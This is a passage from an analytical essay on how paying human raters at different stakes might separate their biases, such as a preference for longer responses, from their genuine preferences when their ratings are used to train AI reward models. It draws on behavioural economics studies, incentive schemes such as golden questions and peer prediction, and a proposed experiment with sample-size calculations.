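To get around the problem, McGranaghan and colleagues asked 900 people for valuations. A participant might say what sure amount of money is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then what prize, at a 20% chance, is as good as a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, the two amounts should be equal apart from errors. An attraction to certainty would make the second amount larger.

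The study found no systematic sign of such a preference. An earlier version of the paper, by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2022), gives the averages for 15 variants of the task. Prospect theory, the best-known alternative to expected utility, predicted that the second amount would be larger by $3.15 to $8.63. The actual differences ranged from −$2.05 to $1.00, and 12 of the 15 were negative.

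The same participants also made ordinary choices, and some of these fit the noise explanation well. In one version, 84 people chose between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, then between a 40% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $30. They valued the first gamble at about $14 on average, so most preferred it. When the chances fell, 17% switched to the safer option and 5% to the riskier one. This is the reverse of the common ratio effect, and slips should produce it when most people prefer the gamble.

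Other choices are harder to explain by noise. When 65 people chose between a certain $22 and a 90% chance of $30, and then between a 20% chance of $22 and an 18% chance of $30, 37% switched to the riskier option and 9% to the safer one. They valued the 90% gamble at about $22 on average, so noise should have caused roughly as many switches in each direction. They may have had a real attraction to certainty that their valuations didn't reveal.

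In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) object that the argument depends on where the noise comes from. If people's desire for $3,000 varies from day to day, dividing the chances of winning by four shrinks the effect of that variation and the difference in value between the options by the same factor, so the same share of people should choose the safer option in both pairs.

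They recommend a stricter test, in which the majority has to change sides. Slips of the kind in the choice formula can pull 88% towards 50% but not past it. Of 143 earlier experiments, 41% show the common ratio effect on this test and 7% show the reverse.

Even this test can go wrong when people differ. In an example from the 2022 version, two-thirds of people prefer the safer option but choose at random when the chances are small. The rest always choose the riskier option. The share choosing the safer option then falls from 67% to 33%, although nobody's preference has changed. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that any test allowing for every such possibility would rarely detect a real effect.

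In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used valuations again, with 2,102 people and a wider range of chances. The valuations did show the effect for problems like the classic one, but it disappeared when the chances fell only slightly. The researchers estimate that about half of the variation in valuations comes from real differences in preference and the rest from noise.

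### When the noise is in the thinking

In these examples, people know what they want but sometimes make mistakes. Some economists make the stronger claim that certain biases result from imprecise thinking. Enke and Graeber (2023) use the term *cognitive uncertainty* for people's awareness that they may not have found the best answer by their own standards. People with this uncertainty may choose an answer nearer the middle.

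Suppose a person would value a 10% chance of winning $100 at $10 if they could think it through. Instead, they start from $50 and move only 60% of the way to $10, so they say $26. For a 90% chance, the same process leads them to say $74 instead of $90. They seem to overvalue small chances and undervalue large ones, although they have no particular feeling about either.

If higher stakes help this person think more precisely, both answers should move outwards. Moving 80% of the way would give $18 and $82. If the person can't think more precisely, the answers should stay the same, however much the person is paid. The base-rate results from Nairobi look more like the second case. But the students there also felt sure of many wrong answers to the card problems, and being aware of their own uncertainty can't explain mistakes like those.

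For the same reason, asking raters how confident they are would not reliably identify their biases. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of spotting mistakes in risky choices: asking people how confident they are, looking for specific misunderstandings, and checking whether people behave the same way in a related task where that behaviour is objectively wrong. The three methods identified different choices as mistakes.

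Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) argue in *Noise and Bias* that imprecision alone does not fully explain people's errors. In their model, people sometimes compare the options carefully but imprecisely, and sometimes use a quick shortcut. The shortcut reduces errors when it points to the better option and adds them when it points to the worse one.

For example, a rater might pick the longer response without further thought in 30% of comparisons, and follow the standard formula in the rest. The table shows how often this rater would choose the better response when it leads by one point:

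| Better response | β = 1, shortcut 30% of the time | β = 2, shortcut 30% of the time | β = 1, shortcut 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer one | 81% | 92% | 76% |
| The shorter one | 51% | 62% | 66% |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points | 10 points |

Higher stakes could make the rater's comparisons more precise, as in the second column of figures, or make the rater use the shortcut less, as in the third. The difference between the rows changes only in the third, so it measures the shortcut separately from the noise.

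A real preference for longer responses could also produce a 30-point difference, but it should matter less when one response is clearly better. If the shorter response is five points better in quality, a rater who uses length as a shortcut still picks the longer one 30% of the time, while a rater who prefers length does so less than 2% of the time. The contrast would be weaker if raters dropped the shortcut whenever one response was obviously bad. A developer would also need to know the differences in quality beforehand.

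The model also predicts that wrong answers will be faster on average than right ones when the shortcut points to the worse option, and slower when it points to the better option. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found both patterns in two experiments, one on people's tendency to stick to initial odds despite new evidence and the other on their attraction to certain prizes.

Evidence on how stakes affect shortcuts is mixed. The Indian loan officers alternated less when they were paid for accuracy, which may mean they relied less on a shortcut. But the people who learned when to press a button for gems were just as biased when more points were at stake.

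### What response times can reveal

The response a rater picks more often isn't always the one they prefer. Suppose a rater prefers B to A by one point, but their impression varies between readings. In 60% of readings it shifts two points towards A, so A seems better by one. In the other 40% it shifts three points towards B, so B seems better by four. The shifts average zero, but the rater picks A 60% of the time.

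Response times can expose this problem, because people usually decide faster when one option seems clearly better. This rater would choose B quickly and A slowly. In 2021, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer turned this regularity into a test that needs no assumption about the shape of the noise, beyond its averaging zero. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, explain the condition. A person who faces the same choice many times reveals a preference for A over B if

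P(A) × F_A(t) ≥ P(B) × F_B(t) for every time t

and the left side is larger for at least one t. P(A) is the share of repetitions in which the person chose A, and F_A(t) is the share of those choices that took no longer than t. In other words, at any cutoff, the person must have made at least as many choices of A as of B within that time.

The rater in the example fails the test for A at short cutoffs, where the rater mostly chooses B, and fails the test for B at long cutoffs. The test is therefore inconclusive, which is better than leading to a wrong conclusion.

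Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to 115 students in Zurich, who made each of 18 choices 11 times. The condition held for 89% of the main choices on average. In three versions of the common ratio problem, between 9% and 14% of the students with clear results preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, compared with between 52% and 65% when the chances were lower. The kind of noise the test allows for can't explain these reversals, so the common ratio effect was real for many students.

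The method often gives less clear results. In three other datasets, the condition failed for 23% to 43% of choices. Raters would also have to judge the same pair many times, and they might remember their earlier verdicts. The test also removes only noise, so a rater who always mistakes length for quality would pass it easily.

Higher stakes usually slow people down, which does no harm if every choice slows by the same proportion. If all of a rater's choices take twice as long, doubling the cutoff includes the same choices. But accuracy pay may slow some choices more than others. A rater might pick the longer response at once but reread both before picking the shorter one. Even if they prefer the shorter response and choose it most of the time, those choices would come late and the test could fail.

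Comparing response times across levels of stakes is also risky, because a slower choice could mean that the responses seem closer in quality or that the rater wants more evidence before deciding. In *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) separated these effects in three experiments. The 164 participants chose between snacks, abstract images or coloured squares worth money. The stakes were consequences for the participants themselves, since some options were worth more to them than others.

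For the same difference in value, people chose faster between two high-value options than between two middling ones and, in most comparisons, more accurately. But when they knew in advance that high-value options were coming, they became more cautious and tended to slow down, though the slowdown was clear in only one of the three experiments. Their response times therefore combined two opposite effects and would not, on their own, have shown how large either was.

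### Letting an AI judge set β

The AI judge that Horter and colleagues use to lower β in effect treats biased choices as noisy ones. If D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a choice is biased, the sensitivity for that comparison is

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with D = 0.3 got a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 got 0.05. When β is close to zero, the comparison has almost no effect on the reward model.

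The experiments used questions designed to reveal biases. One set had 205 questions about eight biases, and the other had about 29,000 about 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one. No human raters took part. Instead, the researchers simulated biased ratings by marking the biased answer as the winner three times out of four. They then trained a small language model on the results and tested how often it gave the unbiased answer to new questions from the larger set:

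| Model | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% |
| Trained with β set by the judge | 67.6% |

On the smaller set, the judge raised the figure from about 10% to 49%, though the test had only 21 questions. Lowering β by the same amount for every comparison did not help on either set, because it weakened the correct ratings as much as the biased ones.

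The method worked only for biases that the judge could recognise. Using the judge's β values instead of a fixed β improved the trained model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time. The improvement was at most one point for the four biases that the judge identified less than 55% of the time.

Another judge score reflected only whether a question was likely to tempt people into a bias. With that score, the trained model gave the unbiased answer 9% of the time, no better than without a judge. To help, the judge had to identify the biased answer, which on questions like these is close to identifying the right one.

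Matters of taste have no right answer for the judge to recognise. Suppose raters compare two replies to someone whose dog has died, one warm and one brisk, and the judge considers a preference for warmth a bias. The raters who chose the warm reply would lose nearly all their influence, while those who chose the brisk one would keep theirs. The AI would learn to be brisk, and nothing in the ratings would show that the judge was wrong.

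Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but defend the method because they use it only where long-running psychological experiments show that people choose less rationally. That defence covers the Linda problem, but it gives a judge little guidance on how much warmth or detail a good answer should have. The judge may also share the raters' biases, since language models pick up biases from human writing and ratings. Horter and colleagues expect models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it, but a judge that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality might fail to recognise that bias in a rater.

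## How to pay for a preference that has no right answer

Paying raters for accuracy requires an answer key, and a preference, such as liking detail, has no correct answer. A developer who wants careful judgments about preferences therefore has to reward something else. The main options are to pay raters for correct answers on a few clear cases, for consistency, or for agreement with other raters, or to give them the results of what they choose.

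### Golden questions

Golden questions are a few comparisons that have an answer key and look like all the others. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, work out how a company should use them to pay raters. The company estimates a rater's care from the golden questions and adds a fixed bonus to the base wage if the estimate reaches a pass mark.

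They model care either as the share of comparisons the rater actually judges, with a coin toss deciding the rest, or as the sensitivity β in the standard choice formula, which runs from 0 for random answers to 1 for full commitment. Both models treat carelessness as noise, so neither includes a rater who saves effort by always picking the longer response.

A self-interested rater will take just enough care to pass. Suppose a careful judgment is right on 98% of golden questions and the pass mark is 85%. A rater who tosses a coin on one comparison in five would pass about 80% of the time with 20 golden questions, and about 94% of the time with 200. Judging every comparison carefully would make the bonus almost certain, raising the chance by about 20 percentage points with 20 questions but only 6 with 200. Extra golden questions make the test more reliable, which also makes it safer for raters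 to do only enough to pass. The company therefore has to raise the pass mark as it adds questions, and Liu and colleagues prove that it gains much less from each extra question than it would if raters did not adapt.

They give two criteria for choosing golden questions. The answer should be nearly certain, because a wrong answer is weak evidence of carelessness when careful people disagree. The questions should also look like the rest, or raters will recognize them and save their effort for them. The researchers suggest taking the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident, then having experts filter them. On most of the six datasets they tested, the reward model agreed with the recorded preference in over 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

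This shortcut could pass on old biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models favoured features such as length and jargon more than people did. If a reward model is confident partly because one response is longer, raters will be paid for choosing the longer one on that golden question, unless an expert notices.

Liu and colleagues tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer response in nine comparisons, two of them golden, and earned a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both golden ones right. For 45 people the golden questions looked ordinary. For the other 45 they contained an instruction such as to select Response 2. The table shows how often people chose the expected response in the other seven comparisons:

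| Golden questions | People who got both right | People who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary-looking questions identify careful raters better. The gap is 11 points in one row and 7 in the other, but with so few people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven comparisons were also fairly clear cases, so we can learn little from the results about close ones.

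Close calls are where a bias towards length does most of its work. Suppose the better response leads by four points in every golden question and is the longer one half the time. Some raters also give a longer response one extra point. The standard choice formula then implies:

| Rater | Correct on golden questions | Picks the longer response when quality is equal |
|---|---|---|
| Careless (β = 0.5), biased towards length | 87.1% | 62% |
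| Careful (β = 1), biased towards length | 97.3% | 73% |
| Careful (β = 1), no bias | 98.2% | 50% |

Becoming careful raises the biased rater's score by 10 points. Removing the bias would add less than one more, so the bonus gives the rater very little reason to remove it. The bonus also makes the bias more visible, because a careful rater acts on it more consistently. If the extra point instead reflects a real taste for detail, that taste survives in the same way. Golden questions therefore remove noise but leave biases and values mixed together.

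A developer could use harder golden questions in which the longer response is slightly worse. Raters with a bias toward length would then fail more often, but so would raters who value detail, and both groups would soon learn that choosing the shorter response earns more. The developer would have decided beforehand that the preference for length was a mistake, when the purpose of comparing stakes was to find out whether it was.

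### Asking the same question twice

Checking raters against an expert works badly when careful people disagree about which response is better, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows. Suppose careful people and experts both split 60–40 on a comparison. A careful rater will agree with an expert 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while a rater who tosses a coin will agree 50% of the time. On three of the four preference datasets the paper examines, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 of a rater's judgments to keep errors reasonably low, and a company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the rating.

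They propose comparing raters with themselves. The company shows some pairs twice and pays according to how often the two verdicts match. If a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully, the chance of a match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ = 0.1, a fully careful rater matches 95% of the time, one who is careful on four comparisons in five matches 86% of the time, and one who always tosses a coin matches 50% of the time. The method needs no expert and no agreement about taste, so a rater with unusual values can earn as much as anyone else.

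But a rater can also be consistent without reading. Someone who always picks the longer response will match 100% of the time and earn more than the careful rater. The formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that careless raters answer at random. If the company swaps the two responses the second time, it can catch raters who always pick the one on the left, but swapping doesn't change which response is longer.

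Paying for consistency could therefore strengthen a length bias. A rater who used to skim and answer somewhat randomly may adopt a fixed rule, such as choosing the longer response, because that is the easiest way to earn the bonus. Raters who find two responses about equally good also have a reason to remember their first verdict, or to choose by something easy to recognise later, such as a bulleted list. The developer would then find that the preference for length held steady or grew as the stakes rose, and under the proposal would count it as a value.

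### Paying raters to agree

Another approach is to pay raters when their verdicts match those of other raters. Suppose each match earns $1, and a rater who prefers the shorter rice answer thinks that 65% of the others will choose the longer one. That rater can expect to earn 35 cents by reporting the real preference and 65 cents by reporting the opposite. If 70% of raters prefer the longer answer and all of them know it, they earn the most by all choosing it. The data would then show a unanimous preference for the longer answer, hiding the 30% of raters who prefer the shorter one.

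Paying raters only for agreement does work under some conditions. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies raters who rank several items and earn more for each pair they order the same way as a randomly chosen peer. It assumes that raters have no reason to favor any item before reading them, and that each rater then gets an imperfect impression of a common underlying order. A rater who finds A better than B has no other clue about the peer's view, so the best guess is that the peer will agree. An honest ranking therefore gives each rater the best chance of reaching any given level of pay, which makes honesty the best choice even for a rater who dislikes risk.

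*Peer prediction* schemes pay raters based on one another's reports, without an answer key. More refined versions try to stop raters from earning money by coordinating on an uninformative answer. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) does this with a bonus and a penalty. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B, while one peer compares a third answer, C, with B, and another compares C with A. A rater who chooses A gains $1 if the first peer prefers C to B, and loses $1 if the second prefers C to A. A rater who chooses B gains $1 if the first peer prefers B to C, and loses $1 if the second prefers A to C.

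If A seems better than B to a rater, then A is probably strong and B is probably weak. The rater might expect C to beat B 60% of the time but to beat A only 40% of the time. Choosing A then earns an average of 20 cents (60 − 40), and choosing B loses 20 cents. If everybody picks whichever response comes first on the screen, the bonus and penalty cancel out and nobody earns anything. Under plain agreement pay, the same strategy would earn everyone the full $1.

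Under the *Bayesian truth serum*, an earlier scheme, raters give both their own verdict and a prediction of how others will answer. The scheme rewards verdicts that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. If the typical prediction is that 20% will choose the shorter answer but 30% do, those who chose it score ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while those who chose the longer one score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. People often think their own view is more common than others think it is. A rater in the minority can therefore expect others to underestimate how common the minority view is, and so expect to score better by reporting it honestly. The disadvantage is that raters must give two answers per comparison instead of one.

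The bonus and penalty protect raters with minority preferences less well, because raters can see which response is longer. Suppose A is long and B is short, and a rater who prefers B knows that most people like length. They might expect C to beat B 65% of the time and A 35% of the time. Honestly choosing B would lose them 30 cents on average, while choosing A would gain them 30 cents. The guarantee of honesty fails here because it assumes the responses look alike before anyone judges their quality.

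Length can also help raters coordinate. If all raters choose the longer response in every pair, and C is equally likely to be the longest, middle or shortest of the three, each rater earns about 33 cents per comparison without reading anything. If they instead read carefully to judge quality, but each gets the order of a pair wrong 20% of the time, their average pay falls to 12 cents because their verdicts match less predictably. The 2026 paper proves that honesty pays best overall only if raters cannot coordinate on some outside ordering of the items, and length gives them one.

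Both papers also tested their schemes on a survey of people's sushi preferences, where no ranking is correct. In the 2024 paper, honest answers generally earned more than altered ones, even though the data did not fully meet the assumptions. Peer prediction can therefore work for tastes that people largely share, but it can't distinguish a shared taste from a shared mistake, since both help raters predict one another.

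### Carrying out one choice at random

Giving raters personal consequences for their choices requires neither an answer key nor other raters. A developer could ask a rater to compare 50 pairs of meal plans, then draw one pair at random and deliver a week of food from the plan the rater chose. Delivering all 50 would be impractical, and the choices would affect one another, since someone who has already chosen three fish dishes may want something else. Because only one pair counts, the rater does best by treating each comparison as if it were that one.

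The draw also lowers the stakes of each comparison. If the worse plan is worth $10 less to the rater, choosing it by mistake costs an average of 20 cents, because the pair has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn. A rater who normally earns $20 an hour makes 33 cents a minute, so an extra minute of reading would not be worth it even if it were sure to prevent the mistake. To raise the stakes, the developer can ask for fewer comparisons, draw more of them, or use choices that matter more to the rater.

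This method gives raters no reason to copy a panel or guess what the majority thinks, so a rater with unusual tastes should report them. But the choices show what raters want for themselves, which may differ from what they think is best for a user, and they still contain any mistake that raters would not notice by thinking harder.

### Payment rules that people misread

Raters also have to understand how their choices affect what they receive. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott tested the kind of selling procedure used in the preference reversal experiments, in which the seller states a minimum price and gets a random offer. People were selling a card they could exchange for $2, so nobody should have valued it at anything else, but the prices they stated did not match its value.

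Cason and Plott traced the difference to a mistake. Some people seem to have treated the procedure as an ordinary sale in which the seller receives the asking price. Someone who makes this mistake might ask for $2.50, hoping to get it. If the random offer is $2.20, they keep the card, exchange it for $2 and lose 20 cents. Later experiments found similar errors, but this misunderstanding could not explain people's choices under closely related rules.

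An economist who didn't know what the card was worth could easily have mistaken the errors for a preference. The stated prices had properties that researchers often cite as evidence that preferences depend on framing. The same could happen with meal plans. A rater who thinks the company will deliver whichever style of plan they choose most often might pick the detailed plan in every pair, even when they prefer the simpler one. That rater would seem to have a strong and consistent taste for detail.

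Even a rule that people understand fairly well can distort their answers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied a popular way of paying people to report how likely they think something is. Participants learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and then had to report that chance. Their report, q, determined their chance of winning $8, which was 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. The table shows these chances, and the overall chance of winning when the true probability of red is 80%:

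| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The honest report gives the best overall chance of winning, and the instructions told participants so. But reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers that chance by only one percentage point, and it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. People who want protection against the unlikely result, or who find it hard to combine the two columns, may therefore move their reports towards 50%.

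When participants saw these chances on the screen, 41.5% of their reports were false, and the false reports tended towards 50%. Another group had the same payment rule and was also told that honesty gave them the best chance, but saw no numbers. Only 21.7% of their reports were false, and these did not tend towards 50%. A third group saw the numbers and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance. In that group, 32.5% of reports were false, again with no tendency towards 50%. A fourth group learned about the incentives only from feedback after each round, and its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

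Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men's greater overconfidence helped explain why more men than women chose to compete in a tournament. The gender gap in confidence reappeared only when participants did not see the numerical incentives.

A developer might use a similar rule to pay raters for reporting how likely an expert panel is to prefer response A. If only the high-stakes group saw the payment table, its reports could move towards 50%. The raters would then seem to have weaker opinions at high stakes, and the proposal would count some of their low-stakes opinions as bias. Giving both groups the same rule and changing only the size of the prize would avoid this confusion, though a larger prize might also make raters hedge more.

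Unpaid questions may sometimes work as well as a payment rule. In *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared the two in an online experiment, testing several payment rules. They report that the rules' theoretical advantages did not always lead to better data.

### What happened when annotators' pay changed

Two experiments in 2025 varied the pay of people working with an AI's suggestions. Both used tasks with right answers, so they can show whether pay improved accuracy but not how pay affects judgments of taste.

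In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone received £1.95. A randomly chosen half could also earn £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%, but this bonus did not improve accuracy.

The reward may have been too small or too hard to win, since a person with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence. But the task may also have required knowledge that people could not gain by trying harder. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required understanding the accounting rules. Time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy.

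Small differences in effort did affect people's verdicts. Some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, and they marked fewer figures as wrong than participants who didn't have to. If a company asks raters to explain only their unusual verdicts, the raters could likewise give fewer of them, even if their opinions stay the same.

Some earlier studies that Beck and colleagues cite found that performance pay made crowdworkers more engaged, while others found no effect. Higher fixed pay did not consistently improve label quality.

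Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Pays Off* that how people were paid strongly affected their behaviour but hardly their accuracy. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept an AI's answer or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 for solving images on which the AI was unsure. All three groups could earn at most £1.80.

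| Bonus for solving images | Accepted the AI's answer | Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 17.1% | 64.3% |
| On every image | 13.0% | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| Only where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 27.2% | 65.3% |

With a bonus on every image, people nearly stopped accepting the AI's answers openly, but they more often chose to solve an image and then entered the same answer as the AI. Some had probably reached that answer themselves, but others said they chose to solve images just to collect the bonus, so the company would often have paid for a copy of the AI's answer instead of the independent judgment it wanted.

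The targeted bonus seemed to work better. On the images where people usually outperformed the AI, accuracy was 57.3% with it and 49.9% with no bonus. Holstein and colleagues report even the one-point differences in overall accuracy as highly significant. But some of their test statistics exceed 100, which is implausible for groups of 60 people whose behaviour varied. The analysis therefore probably overstates how precise the results are.

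### Why checking a better AI costs more

Pay for accuracy also becomes less effective as the AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study a worker who receives an AI's answer and can either submit it unchanged or make an effort to check it. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e), the final answer is correct with probability

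1 − p(1 − q(e))

Checking the AI's answers helps only when the AI is wrong. If it is wrong once in a hundred answers, a worker who accepts every answer without checking is still right 99% of the time and earns nearly the whole bonus.

Suppose that effort runs from 0 to 1, the chance of catching an error equals the effort, and effort e costs the worker e²/2 dollars in time and trouble. A worker paid R dollars for each correct answer then chooses effort R × p. Getting the worker to catch half the errors requires R = 0.5/p, although the effort itself is worth only 12.5 cents:

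| AI's error rate | Pay needed for each correct answer | Average pay per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | $2.25 |
| 5% | $10.00 | $9.75 |
| 1% | $50.00 | $49.75 |

Yin and colleagues prove that this problem affects every payment rule that depends only on which answers are correct and never pays less for more correct answers. A prize for a high overall score might slow the rise in cost, but the cost still grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The same holds for spot checks, golden questions drawn from ordinary tasks, and pay based on agreement with other workers. The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. A company could keep average pay low by fining workers heavily for each mistake, but few people would accept a job where one oversight could cost them $49.

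The proposed solution is to plant tasks in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong, and to pay a bonus for correcting them. If 10% of tasks are planted and each correction earns $5, the worker in the example again catches half the errors, however accurate the AI usually is. The average bonus is 25 cents per task. This works only if workers can't tell which errors are planted, so the planted errors need to resemble the AI's natural mistakes. Companies can make them by altering the AI's answers or by reusing mistakes that someone has already corrected.

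Testing raters with planted errors still requires a right answer. A developer can plant a false claim in a response to see whether a rater notices it, but can't plant an error in a matter of taste without first deciding which taste is wrong.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters who compare responses from scratch can create the same problem by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict. Holstein and colleagues' participants show that people will present an AI's answer as their own when that pays. But those participants already had the answer in front of them, so their behaviour doesn't show how often raters go looking for one. Copying is also hard to detect in comparisons, because the rater only clicks on a response and writes nothing that might sound like a chatbot.

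Most of the payment schemes above would reward raters for letting a chatbot choose for them. Golden questions with nearly certain answers are the ones a chatbot is most likely to get right, especially if a reward model selected them. A chatbot would also tend to give similar verdicts when it sees the same pair twice, and raters who use the same chatbot would tend to agree with one another. Only personal consequences give raters a reason to make sure the verdict fits their own tastes, and even then they may decide the chatbot's choice is good enough.

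Higher stakes could make copying more common. A rater who earns a few cents for a correct answer may not bother to open a chatbot, while one who could earn $5 might consult it on every comparison. If the chatbot favours shorter answers than the rater does, the preference for length will shrink at high stakes, and under the proposal the difference will count as the rater's bias. But the high-stakes ratings would reflect the chatbot's preferences, so an AI trained on them to learn human values would learn those preferences instead.

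## An experiment that varies the stakes for raters

No published study appears to have varied the stakes for people who rate AI output in order to separate their biases from their values. In the closest experiment, Beck and colleagues offered some annotators a bonus for accuracy, but every item had a known answer and the researchers did not change a feature suspected of causing bias.

Nobody has run the experiment proposed below, and its figures for how raters would behave are assumptions. It tests length, but a developer could test flattery or list formatting in the same way.

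### The parts of the experiment

The developer starts with 60 prompts and two responses to each, A and B. As Bharadwaj and colleagues did, the developer prepares a padded and a plain version of each response. Some raters compare the padded A with the plain B, and others compare the plain A with the padded B.

The padding must not add anything useful. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three annotators compared each of 250 lengthened answers with the original to check that the quality had not fallen. In this experiment, the developer also needs to know that the quality has not risen, and annotators who are swayed by length are poor judges of that. A safer check is to list the claims in both versions and reject any padding that adds a claim.

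Some comparisons have a known answer and are hidden among the others. Each rater is randomly assigned to earn nothing, $1 or $5 for each of these they answer correctly. Unlike in the loan officers' pay schemes, a correct choice earns the same whichever response it favours. The prompts are the same at every pay level, because raising the stakes by choosing more complex cases would probably change the quality of the responses too. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, AI answers failed much more often when the clinical case was longer. Raters should be randomly assigned within each team and each day, because Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that raters who share working conditions may drift together.

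A session has 40 comparisons and takes about an hour:

| Part | What raters do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Three pay levels | Earn $0, $1 or $5 per correct known answer | One increase in pay could be too small to reduce a bias, or large enough to make raters choke |
| 20 ordinary pairs | Judge each pair once, with either A or B padded | A and B differ in quality |
| 10 test comparisons | Find the better of two equally long responses, at several levels of difficulty | Sensitivity β changes with care or anxiety |
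| 6 length traps | Find the correct response, which is the shorter one in three and the longer one in three | Pay may not reduce mistakes about length |
| 4 repeats | Judge an earlier pair again | Some judgments are noise |
| Response times | Nothing extra | Some raters may not be reading |
| Short questionnaire | Report effort and nervousness | Anxiety can look like lack of effort |

The length traps matter most for interpreting the results. Suppose raters find the correct response 90% of the time when it is the longer one and 60% of the time when it is the shorter one. The 30-point gap measures how much length misleads them. If the gap shrinks as pay rises, paying for accuracy can correct at least some mistakes about length. If it doesn't, a preference for length that persists in the ordinary pairs as pay rises could easily also be a mistake that pay doesn't correct.

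Showing raters the same comparison twice measures their noise without requiring a known correct answer. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A rater who picks the better response 73% of the time should give the same verdict twice in 61% of cases, and doubling β would raise that to 79%. But a rater who always chooses the longer response is also consistent, so repeats can't replace the test comparisons. Repeats also don't show whether raters interpret the instructions differently. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, so the instructions should define the word.

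The developer should also shuffle the order of the comparisons, because raters may speed up as they go. Beck and colleagues' annotators spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 on each of the rest.

Raters could share the known answers if there were only a few golden questions. Liu and colleagues suggest using between a few tens and a hundred, and each rater could see a random selection.

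### How many judgments it takes

The main question is whether the pull of length is weaker at $5 than at $0. Take the earlier example, with a value gap of −0.4 and a pull of 1.0 at low stakes. Suppose the bonus lowers the pull to 0.75 and β stays at 1. Two pay levels and two versions of each pair make four cells:

| Pay | Padded response | Log-odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A (p) | 1 / [p(1 − p)] |
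|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | A | 0.60 | 64.6% | 4.37 |
| $0 | B | −1.40 | 19.8% | 6.30 |
| $5 | A | 0.35 | 58.7% | 4.12 |
| $5 | B | −1.15 | 24.0% | 5.47 |

Moving the padding from B to A raises the log-odds by 2.0 at $0 and by 1.5 at $5, a difference of 0.5. The last column shows the variance of the estimated log-odds, multiplied by the number of judgments in the cell. The four figures add up to about 20.3. The number of judgments needed in each cell is

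(1.96 + 0.84)² × 20.3 / 0.5² ≈ 640

where 1.96 is the cutoff for significance at the 5% level and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing it. The four cells need about 2,560 judgments in total. If the bonus halved the pull, 155 per cell would be enough. If it lowered the pull by only a tenth, each cell would need about 4,100.

This calculation assumes that every judgment is independent, but a rater who follows the padding once is likely to do so again. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction that multiplies the sample by

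1 + (m − 1)ρ

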